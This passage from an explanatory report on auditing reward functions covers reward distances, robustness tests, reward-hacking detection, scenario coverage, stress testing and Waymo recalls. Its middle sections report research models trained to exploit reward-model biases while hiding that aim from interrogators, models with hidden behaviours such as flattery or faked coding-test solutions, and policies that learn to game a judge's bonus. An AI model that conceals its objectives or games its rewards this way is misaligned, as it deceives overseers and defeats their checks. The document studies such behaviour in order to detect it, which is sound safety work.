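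Knox and colleagues also recommend their checks for learned rewards, because trusting one blindly would be unacceptable in a task like driving. In principle, an auditor can use the reward model to score a safe arrival, a crash and a parked car, and then do the same arithmetic with those scores.

A reward model that scores each moment of a drive and learned from pairs of equal-length clips can misrank drives of different lengths. Shifting every moment's score by the same amount doesn't change how two equal-length clips compare, so the data cannot determine that amount. Suppose that the 10 km trip takes 20 minutes and that the reward model happens to subtract an extra 10 units per minute. Arriving safely now scores −190, staying parked for 20 minutes scores −200, and crashing after 10 minutes scores −195 because the run ends early. The crash now ranks above staying parked, although the extra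 subtraction changes none of the model's predictions about equal-length clips.

An auditor can avoid the trap by giving all three drives the same length. If the wrecked car stands still for the remaining 10 minutes, the crash scores −295 and the drives are again ranked correctly. But if the developer then trains a policy in a simulator that ends each run at a crash, the ranking will be wrong during training. The auditor should therefore also run the check with the training simulator's rules for ending a run.

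### Searching for broken rules automatically

Software can do part of the audit when designers write the reward by hand. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents a reward as an *automaton*, a diagram of states with rules for moving between them. Separate totals for safety, comfort and progress rise or fall depending on the state. The designer combines the automaton with a model of the vehicle and writes rules that should always hold, for example that no reward should increase once a situation becomes unsafe. A program called a model checker then searches the combined model for a sequence of events that breaks a rule, so the designer can find faults before training starts.

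In the published example, a collision divides the safety total by a large number such as 100. One of the rules concerns whether other gains could make up for this loss, which is worth checking because the loss depends on the car's total before the collision. With a divisor of 100, a car with a total of 200 would lose 198 units, but a car with a total of 2 would lose only 1.98.

The search is far more thorough than a person checking a few invented drives. But it covers only the situations in the vehicle model and the rules the designer wrote. If the model contains no parked vans that hide pedestrians, the search cannot produce a counterexample involving one.

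### Measuring the distance from a reference reward

An auditor who already has a trusted reward function can measure how far a new one is from it. Skalse and Abate warn that simply subtracting one from the other can mislead, so a useful distance has to ignore differences that cannot affect which policy is best.

The best-known measure for comparing reward functions is EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. It cancels out two kinds of harmless difference. The first is a change of scale, or a constant added to every reward. The second is *potential shaping*, which gives each state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The value added when a policy enters a state is subtracted when it leaves, so shaping does not change the best policy.

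EPIC removes the hints by putting both rewards into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states, and $A$ is an action, all drawn at random from distributions that the auditor chooses. If a reward contains potential shaping, every $\Phi$ in this expression cancels. The auditor then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a set of test transitions. The distance is

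$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

It is 0 when the two rewards agree apart from scale and hints, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

The delivery vehicle shows how much the distance between the learned reward and the intended one depends on the test transitions. If we treat each pass of a hidden crossing as a single step from the same starting point, there are no hints to cancel. If the vehicle also slows on half of the test passes, the distance is as follows.

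| Collisions in the test data | Distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 of the passes at full speed | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 of the passes at full speed | 0.0001 |

All three distances are tiny, even though one reward makes the vehicle slow down at every hidden crossing and the other makes it slow down at none. Adding more collisions shrinks the distance, because both rewards then consist almost entirely of collision penalties and differ mainly in scale.

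Comparing the *expected* reward of the two actions gives a very different result. The two reward functions rank slowing and keeping speed in opposite orders, so the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1, the largest possible value. A small distance is therefore reassuring only if the test includes the choices that matter and reflects their risks.

Later measures address some of these weaknesses. DARD (2022) uses a model of the environment to avoid comparing rewards on transitions that could never happen. STARC (2023) defines a family of distances that give upper and lower limits on the worst regret that could result from optimising one reward instead of the other.

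These methods all need a trusted reference, so they are most useful in simulations where researchers wrote the true reward. Outside simulations, an auditor might use accident statistics or careful expert judgement to build a reference for a small set of situations, and compare the reward model with it there. An auditor can also measure the distance between two reward models to find where they disagree, although two models that learned from similar data may share a mistake.

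### Testing whether a change of style unsettles a reward model

Some audits need no reference because they test whether a reward model is consistent with itself. For example, a model that prefers one answer to another should still prefer it when the user's question contains a typing error. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test for the reward models used to train language models.

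The test starts with pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. For each pair, the auditor uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into the reward model's confidence in the better answer. The auditor then makes the same kind of change to every pair, such as adding typos to the questions, and recomputes the confidence. The loss for each pair is the old confidence minus the new one.

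An average loss above zero could be luck. If the change had no systematic effect, each loss would be as likely to be negative as positive. The auditor therefore computes a test statistic, the average loss divided by its standard error, and compares it with values from randomized versions of the data. Each version randomly keeps or flips the sign of each loss. If the original statistic is 2.5 and 5 of 999 random versions give at least 2.5, the p-value is $(5+1)/(999+1)$, or 0.6%.

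With enough pairs, even a small loss gives a small p-value. Suppose that confidence falls by 5 percentage points on average and that the losses have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 pairs, the statistic is 2.5. With 10,000 pairs, an average fall of only half a point gives the same statistic. Zang and colleagues therefore also report an *effect size*, the average loss divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.025 in the second. A reward model fails if the loss is statistically significant and larger than a tolerance set by the auditor.

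If each of the ten kinds of change is tested independently with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The method uses a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the failures it reports. The standard procedure ranks the p-values and sets a threshold that depends on how many are small. Zang and colleagues' version loosens the threshold for groups of tests in which real effects seem common.

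#### What the test found

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of change. Five were made to the question: emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link and typing errors. The other five were made to the answers: synonyms, greater length, structured formatting, translation, and translation combined with length and formatting.

On general conversation, the paper reports that 21 of the 26 models failed on both groups of changes, but its detailed results show that 15 lost a significant amount of confidence in both, seven in only one and four in neither. Changes to the answers did more damage than changes to the questions. Translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and synonyms did so for 20. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on conversation and safety.

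To test whether such weaknesses matter, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. They used each to train two language models, one on ordinary data and one on the changed data. GPT-5, instructed to ignore style, then judged which of the two gave better answers. The higher a reward model's risk score, the worse the language model trained on changed data did in these comparisons, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

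The correlation is strong, but it comes from ten reward models at opposite ends of the scale, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation. The training also used the same collection of conversations as the audit. The result is good evidence that the audit predicts problems with similar changes in similar conversations, but weaker evidence about anything else.

The audit would not catch the delivery vehicle's error, because it tests only changes that should not matter, such as the weather or the colour of the van. The learned reward puts keeping speed 0.9 units ahead of slowing, which corresponds to 71% confidence. If that figure stayed at 71% under all these changes, the reward would be consistent but still wrong. To look for an underrated danger, an auditor could use the same statistics with a change that should matter, such as placing a van in front of the pavement, and test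 whether the preference shifts far enough.

### Tracing a habit back to its reward

An audit can also begin with a trained model that does something odd. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming at first, but the habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

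The first clue was that "Nerdy", a personality users could choose in ChatGPT, produced 66.7% of the mentions of goblins but only 2.5% of all responses. Its instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

Its researchers collected the model's answers during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the rewards for answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for answers that did not. Comparing answers to the same task matters because a topic such as fantasy games might lead to both more of these words and higher rewards. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

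That did not explain why goblins also appeared when the Nerdy personality was off. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with the personality on and off, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, even though only the Nerdy condition received the reward. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy condition to the other. Answers from reinforcement learning had also been included in the examples for later training, which could reinforce the habit again. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and more than expected of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

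OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But the effects of a reward error can persist after the reward is removed. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so its coding tool needed an instruction to limit mentions of creatures.

The comparison does not prove that the reward favoured the words themselves, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Scoring the same answer with and without a goblin would test whether the word itself raised the reward. The evidence is still stronger than for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, where OpenAI suspected a new reward signal but published no comparison of its scores.

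The same method could reveal that a reward function undervalues a danger, if an auditor compared answers with and without a safety warning. But OpenAI started from a visible habit that its employees found funny and kept reporting, and a missing warning is much harder to notice.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a language model's hidden objective. It trained the model to please reward models by exploiting their supposed biases, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Because only one team had such limited access, the difference in results could also reflect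 the teams' skill.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from a public one. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it does not belong. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases. It also exploited five biases that this second stage had left out, so it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models instead of just how to exploit specific biases. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when questioned.

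Before that last stage, an automated interrogator could get the model to admit its secret. Afterwards the model almost never admitted it, even when the interrogator already knew it. Two less direct methods, having the model write the user's next message and having it complete a description of a misbehaving assistant, also failed. In Anthropic's original model, these had exposed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively.

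Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature became active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or exploited other biases. It also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

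#### Later methods and benchmarks

AI systems have since taken over some of the auditors' work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that uncovered the hidden goal using conversation, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internals. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words before and after its final training. In a model with the 52 biases, it found words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases, as well as "AI", which hints at their common theme. An auditor needs the earlier version of the model for this comparison.

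One hidden objective is not much to judge auditing methods by, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour per run.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs in which one of its guesses was right |
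|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that opens the target's answers in many different ways | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that sets up many user messages for the target to write | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that supplies many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

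The best tools did not look inside the model. This need not contradict the 2025 audit, because an agent can have useful evidence and fail to use it. In one case, an internal tool pointed to the format of programming problems, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent did not work out that the model was faking solutions to coding tests. The honesty adjustment made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those.

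The hardest models to audit had learned from examples of the behaviour rather than descriptions of it, and had then received the stronger training against confessing. Success on these models averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. This is discouraging for reward audits, because a policy trained on a wrong reward also learns from behaviour rather than from a description of its goal. But an ordinary wrong reward does not train a model to hide anything.

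Like a hidden crossing, one behaviour appeared only in a particular situation. The model gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditing agent that used ordinary conversation rarely noticed this. When a tool made the model write many user messages, some of the imaginary users mentioned that they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this. With the tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool worked because the situation was prominent in the model's training. A danger that training barely covered would leave fewer traces for the tool to find.

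### Detecting when exploitation begins

An auditor with the records of a training run can also look for the moment when a policy starts to exploit an error in the reward. In ordinary training nobody knows the true moment, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced errors deliberately. A language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had an irrelevant feature. The feature was a particular word, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a fixed format. The policy was trained only on the total score, but the researchers recorded the two parts separately.

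The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of bias and task tested. A model trained on medical questions scored 47.4 on a health benchmark without the bonus, and 36.1 when the second judge rewarded self-praise.

They dated the start of exploitation to the first training step at which both the gap between the total score and the clean score had passed a threshold and the irrelevant feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Because the choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent result, along with the full range.

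Exploitation started between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when good answers early in training already tended to have the exploited feature, because training then rewarded both together. Self-praise was at first correlated with worse answers, and the policy took much longer to start exploiting it.

Wang and colleagues then built an agent to find the starting point from the records. It received the questions, answers, criteria and total scores, but not the clean scores or any information about the bias. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, and narrowed down the step where the change began.

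| Task and rewarded feature | Start of exploitation (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical questions, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Following instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Following instructions, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Medical questions, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Following instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

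The estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the fixed format, which spread gradually. General-purpose coding agents also detected exploitation in all six runs but dated it less accurately. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed all three medical runs, even with access to the scores. A single answer containing a blessing looks harmless, and only comparing answers over time shows that blessings have become dominant.

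The experiments used one small policy model and one bias at a time, but a real reward may have many errors that develop together. The comparison also included only runs with exploitation, so it does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

Comparing early and late behaviour could also help with the delivery vehicle, which slows at about half of the hidden crossings early in training and at almost none by the end. But if one decision in 1,000 is made at a hidden crossing, this drop lowers the vehicle's overall rate of slowing by only 0.05 percentage points. To see the change, the auditor would have to separate the records of those crossings from the rest.

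## Checking which dangerous situations the tests have covered

An auditor can pick out the records of hidden crossings only if someone has listed hidden crossings as a type of situation. *Scenario coverage* is the share of the listed types that appear in the data or the tests. Developers use "coverage" for three different things, and a high figure for one can hide a gap in another.

### Training data, test cases and actual driving

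Coverage can refer to the comparisons used to train the reward model, the cases testers used to check it, or the situations the trained vehicle gets into. Here are four situations for the delivery vehicle.

| Situation | In the training comparisons | In the test cases | Occurs when the trained vehicle drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in plain view, vehicle brakes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Van hides the pavement, vehicle slows | Yes | Yes | No |
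| Van hides the pavement, vehicle keeps its speed | No | No | Yes |
| Hedge hides the pavement, vehicle keeps its speed | No | Yes | Yes |

The tests cover three of the four situations but miss one that the vehicle gets into on every route. The testers staged the hedge scene themselves but took their van scenes from the training clips. Those clips came from careful drivers who always slowed for a van, so no test shows the vehicle passing a van without slowing. If the list had recorded only the place ("van hides the pavement") and not what the vehicle does there, both the training data and the tests would have appeared to cover vans.

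The developer needs new comparisons to fill gaps in the training data and new test cases to fill gaps in the tests. The last column changes whenever the developer retrains the vehicle, so the developer has to measure it again each time. For a chatbot, the three columns would be the answers raters compared, the answers in the benchmark, and the answers the trained model gives users.

### From a hazard to a list of scenarios

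Two international standards, both published in 2022, describe how to build such a list for road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that are dangerous because their design is inadequate, even though nothing in them is broken. A collision penalty set at a hundredth of the right size is an example of such a design flaw. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios and fix the problems they find, but they also have to look for unknown ones.

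ISO 34502 sets out a scenario-based process for evaluating automated driving. It groups sources of danger by the task they interfere with: perceiving the surroundings, judging the traffic or controlling the vehicle.

The developer of the delivery vehicle first states the *operating domain*, the conditions in which the vehicle may drive. These might be city streets with a limit of 40 km/h, by day or night, on dry or wet roads but never in snow. The developer then picks a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and works backwards to its possible causes. A parked van can hide the pedestrian, the pedestrian can step out suddenly, and a wet road can lengthen the braking distance. Each of these becomes a factor with a range of values. The developer can leave out icy roads only if the vehicle actually stops operating when it snows.

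Accident reports are another source of factors. According to NHTSA, the child a Waymo car struck in Santa Monica in January 2026 ran out during school drop-off, when other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A list with only a single parked van on an otherwise empty street would leave out those factors.

### Counting combinations

Dangers often come from several factors at once, so developers count combinations of values. Take three factors with two values each. The pavement is either clear or hidden by a van, the pedestrian either waits or steps out, and it is either day or night. That makes eight possible scenes. A tester who can afford only four might choose these:

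| Test | Pavement | Pedestrian | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Waits | Day |
| 2 | Clear | Steps out | Night |
| 3 | Hidden by a van | Waits | Night |
| 4 | Hidden by a van | Steps out | Day |

These four tests include all 12 ways to pair a value of one factor with a value of another, so the tester can truthfully report 100% coverage of pairs. But the tests include only four of the eight full combinations, and one of those missing is a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van at night.

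Covering pairs of values is popular because covering every full combination quickly becomes impossible. Ten factors with four values each give 720 pairs but 1,048,576 full combinations. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests driving systems, said the large number of dimensions was a key limitation of their scenario testing.

A coverage percentage also counts every combination as equally important. A tester who runs seven of the eight scenes above has covered 87.5% of them, whichever one is missing.

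### How many uneventful crossings are enough

Instead of staging scenes, a developer could simply let the vehicle drive and count collisions. If each crossing carries a probability $p$ of harm, the chance of $n$ crossings in a row without harm is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 100,000, this chance must be at most 5% when $p$ is exactly 1 in 100,000:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.00001)} \approx 300{,}000.$$

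A vehicle that passes 100 hidden crossings a day would need more than eight years to collect enough crossings. If it has one collision, the number required rises to about 474,000. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000,000, the indifference point of the intended reward, would take about 3 million crossings without harm.

A good vehicle can fail this test by bad luck. If its true risk is 1 in 1,000,000 per crossing, it has a 26% chance of hitting someone within its first 300,000 crossings. The calculation also assumes that these crossings are typical of later ones and that the vehicle stays the same. A software update that changes how the vehicle behaves at crossings invalidates the earlier count.

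Testing whether the vehicle slows down takes far less time than waiting for it to cause harm. In a simulator or on a closed track, a tester can park a van beside a crossing, hide a dummy behind the van, and measure the delivery vehicle's speed as it passes. Since the vehicle never slows at such crossings, a single run exposes the problem.

The tester needs a pass mark that does not come from the reward. One possible rule is that the vehicle must be able to stop for a person who appears 10 metres ahead. A vehicle with speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$ stops in

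$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the vehicle needs 14.4 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 9.1 metres from 30 km/h. To pass, it must therefore be travelling no faster than about 30 km/h on a dry road, or about 25 km/h on a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s². This calculation does not use the collision penalty. If the tester had instead checked whether the vehicle chose the action with the higher expected reward, keeping speed would have passed by 0.9 units.

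A tester can reject the vehicle after one failed run but needs more than one good run to accept it. To show with 95% confidence that the vehicle slows properly on at least 99% of crossings of this kind, the tester needs 299 staged runs without a failure. The result applies only to the kinds of crossing that the tester staged.

### Making rare events common

Simulators can produce dangerous scenes much more often than real traffic does, and a method called *importance sampling* corrects for the exaggeration afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator. After $n$ simulated runs, the estimated real probability of a collision is

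$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{collision in run } i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Each collision is weighted by how often its scene occurs in reality divided by how often it occurs in the simulator. On one in 100,000 real passes, a pedestrian steps out too late for the delivery vehicle to avoid a collision. If the simulator makes this happen on every second pass, each collision gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. In 1,000 runs there would be about 500 collisions, and the estimate would be 500 × 0.00002/1,000, which matches the real rate of 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Achieving the same precision without importance sampling would take about 100 million runs.

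The method depends on knowing $p$, but *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that such a probability model is rarely available in realistic tests of autonomous systems. For the crossing, the developer would need to know how often people step out from behind vans.

The estimate can also be wrong if the simulator includes one danger often and another too rarely. Suppose people step out from behind hedges as often as from behind vans, but the simulator includes a hedge in only one run in 10,000. With 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that no hedge appears, and the estimate is half the true risk. If one appears, its collision has a weight of 0.1, and the estimate jumps to more than five times the true risk. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to harmful answers from language models, calls this problem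 under-coverage. It warns that estimates can collapse even when the sampling produces many more failures than before.

### Training an opponent to cause a crash

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. A second agent controls the surroundings of the system under test and earns reward for causing a failure with events that are as ordinary as possible. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), researchers used this method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of collisions. They found several categories of near collision and reported them to the system's developers.

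Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The opponent chose how the pedestrians accelerated and how much noise the car's sensors had. It lost points at each step, and lost more for more unusual choices. If the run ended without a collision, it lost another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The distance penalty encouraged the opponent to bring the car and a pedestrian closer together even before it had found a collision.

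The car braked for the nearest pedestrian in the road and ignored anyone still on the kerb. The opponent found this weakness and caused collisions in all three starting arrangements tested. A reward that counts only detected pedestrians could produce a car with a similar weakness. Koren and colleagues already knew about their car's weakness and had deliberately kept the car simple, so the result shows that the search works, but not that it can find weaknesses researchers don't know about.

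In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (July 2026) tested a much better driver, the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. They simulated a motorway scene where another vehicle cuts in, and disturbed the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random disturbances. By the arithmetic above, its crash rate under these disturbances could still be as high as 0.15%.

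They then trained two searches on 1,000 runs each and evaluated each on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in about 95% of its runs. The other search began with random disturbances, kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, trained a generative model to produce more like them, and repeated the process. It caused only nine collisions, but the disturbances behind them were much more probable. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

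None of these figures is the truck's crash rate on the road, because the researchers deliberately assumed sensors no better than a safety specification would allow and did not test how well the simulation matches reality. Adaptive stress testing also tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) states that searches of this type usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. A 95% success rate is therefore possible even when coverage is very narrow.

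### Dangerous scenes for cars and drones

Generated scenes can also serve as training material. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, in which an attacker controls the surrounding traffic while a driver learns to cope with it. The ideal attacker picks scene $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{-J(x)/\tau},$$

where $p(x)$ is how likely the scene is in ordinary traffic and $J(x)$ is the return that the driver would get in it. Scenes that are bad for the driver become more common, and a smaller $\tau$ strengthens the effect.

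A driver trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 16.8% of replayed real scenes and 40.7% of the scenes that ADV-0 generated. Drivers crashed less often when they had trained with ADV-0 rather than only on replayed traffic. Averaged over six learning algorithms, the crash rate fell from 37% to 29% in the generated scenes and from 21% to 16% in ordinary replayed traffic.

Earlier attackers usually tried only to cause collisions. ADV-0's attacker tries to lower the driver's own reward by any means, so it also found other failures, such as cars stalling at intersections. This is a weakness for a developer who doubts the reward. If the delivery vehicle's reward ignored pedestrians whom the sensors had not detected, hitting one would not lower the return, so the attacker would have no incentive to stage that collision.

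A collision penalty of 10,000 would be large enough for the attacker to target hidden crossings, but training on the cases it generates might then hide the error in the penalty. Once pedestrians step out on more than one generated pass in 10,000, slowing down has the higher expected return even with this penalty. The vehicle would behave well at hidden crossings as long as its training exaggerated the danger there, but the error would remain in the reward for the next vehicle trained on it.

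Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer*, looked for failures in a traffic-management system for delivery drones. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on records of earlier stress tests to choose which disturbance to apply to which drone. In more than 700 hours of simulation, it found high-risk scenes over eight times as efficiently as tests guided by experts.

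The comparison is biased towards the new method because the developers had already used the older tests to find and fix bugs, so the remaining bugs were hard for those tests to find. However, that is when a developer would want a new method. The model also spread its tests less evenly than the experts, who divided theirs equally among four types of disturbance. In one of the two test regions, the model used two types for 78% of its tests. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it may neglect the others.

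### Auditing a faulty checker

When developers train language models on mathematics or code, a program often checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it passes. This program can accept wrong answers, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (September 2026) studied how many of these errors a developer could discover.

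They prove that a developer cannot detect the problem from the training record alone. The record contains every question, answer and score, but it would look the same if all the accepted answers were right. Collecting more scores from the same checker does not help, so the developer needs *audits*, in which someone establishes whether an accepted answer is correct.

Moya and colleagues used the audits to adjust training. At each step, they estimated which change to the model would make the wrongly accepted answers more likely, then adjusted the model in the opposite direction. In a simplified simulation with a fixed set of possible answers, they varied the share of wrongly accepted answers that the audits covered. When the share was small, the model still exploited the checker frequently at the end of training, but the final rate of exploitation fell to nearly zero as the share grew.

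They also trained a small language model to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The checker tested only the last pair, so the reward was in effect missing a term for all the earlier ones. Each question included a hint with the correct last pair and errors earlier on, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint.

| Accepted answers audited | Correct answers after training | Answers that exploited the checker |
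|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| All | 97.2% | 1.7% |

Without audits, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, so training looked almost perfect by that measure. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers removed most of the exploitation and took an average of 72 audits per run. Higher audit rates showed no steady trend. Exploitation was slightly higher when half of the answers were audited than when a quarter were, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

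"A quarter" means something different in each experiment. In the simulation, the audits covered a fixed set and never checked the wrong answers outside it. In the language model experiment, each accepted answer had the same chance of an audit, so any kind of error among them could be audited. Random selection is therefore a useful addition to a fixed list of scenarios. It worked with so few audits because exploitation was extremely common. If only one accepted answer in 1,000 had been wrong, 72 random audits would have had a 7% chance of including one.

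### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, noting that the cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had probably happened before.

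Waymo explained the cause in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. While waiting for a school bus, a car could classify itself as obstructing the bus and move off to clear the way. The feature predated the error, which appeared only after a software release in August changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do.

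Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and the company finished updating the cars on 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In the updated software, moving out of the way no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to.

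Another incident followed on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. According to the federal accident investigators' preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), five other vehicles also passed the bus. The investigators had not yet determined the probable cause.

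In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one violation, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

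Waymo disputes that its cars are unsafe near school buses. Its chief safety officer expressed confidence that they do better than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). The company also says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and reports it.

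Neither Waymo nor the investigators attribute any of this to a reward function. Waymo's recall report describes a wrong order of priorities, but an engineer can build such an order into a system without any learning. The case is still useful evidence about test coverage. A test called "stops for a school bus" would have passed if it ended when the car stopped, because the error came afterwards. Results from before the August release would also have been misleading. A test of the software alone could not have revealed that a remote assistant might give the wrong answer.

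Waymo's cars made a similar series of errors at road works. On 18 May 2026, seven of them drove between cones into closed motorway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had wrongly put avoiding other hazards first, or both. Six cars had already entered construction zones in Phoenix in April. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, so a larger fleet doesn't protect against it. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two more recalls in November, one of them again for closed motorway lanes, days after California had barred its cars from motorways.

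### Situations that are not on the list

When the same people write the reward and the test scenarios, the scenarios tend to have the same gaps as the reward. Designers who never thought of hidden pedestrians will leave them out of both, and the vehicle can pass every test despite the omission. The risk is greatest when designers write one scenario for each term in the reward. A separate team that starts from accident records and has not seen the reward is less likely to repeat the omission, although it may share assumptions common across the industry.

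Automated searches do not remove this problem, because they only vary what the simulator contains. Koren and colleagues' opponent could move pedestrians and add sensor noise, but it could not add a parked van. Someone also has to define what counts as a failure, so a search for collisions would not have found a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone.

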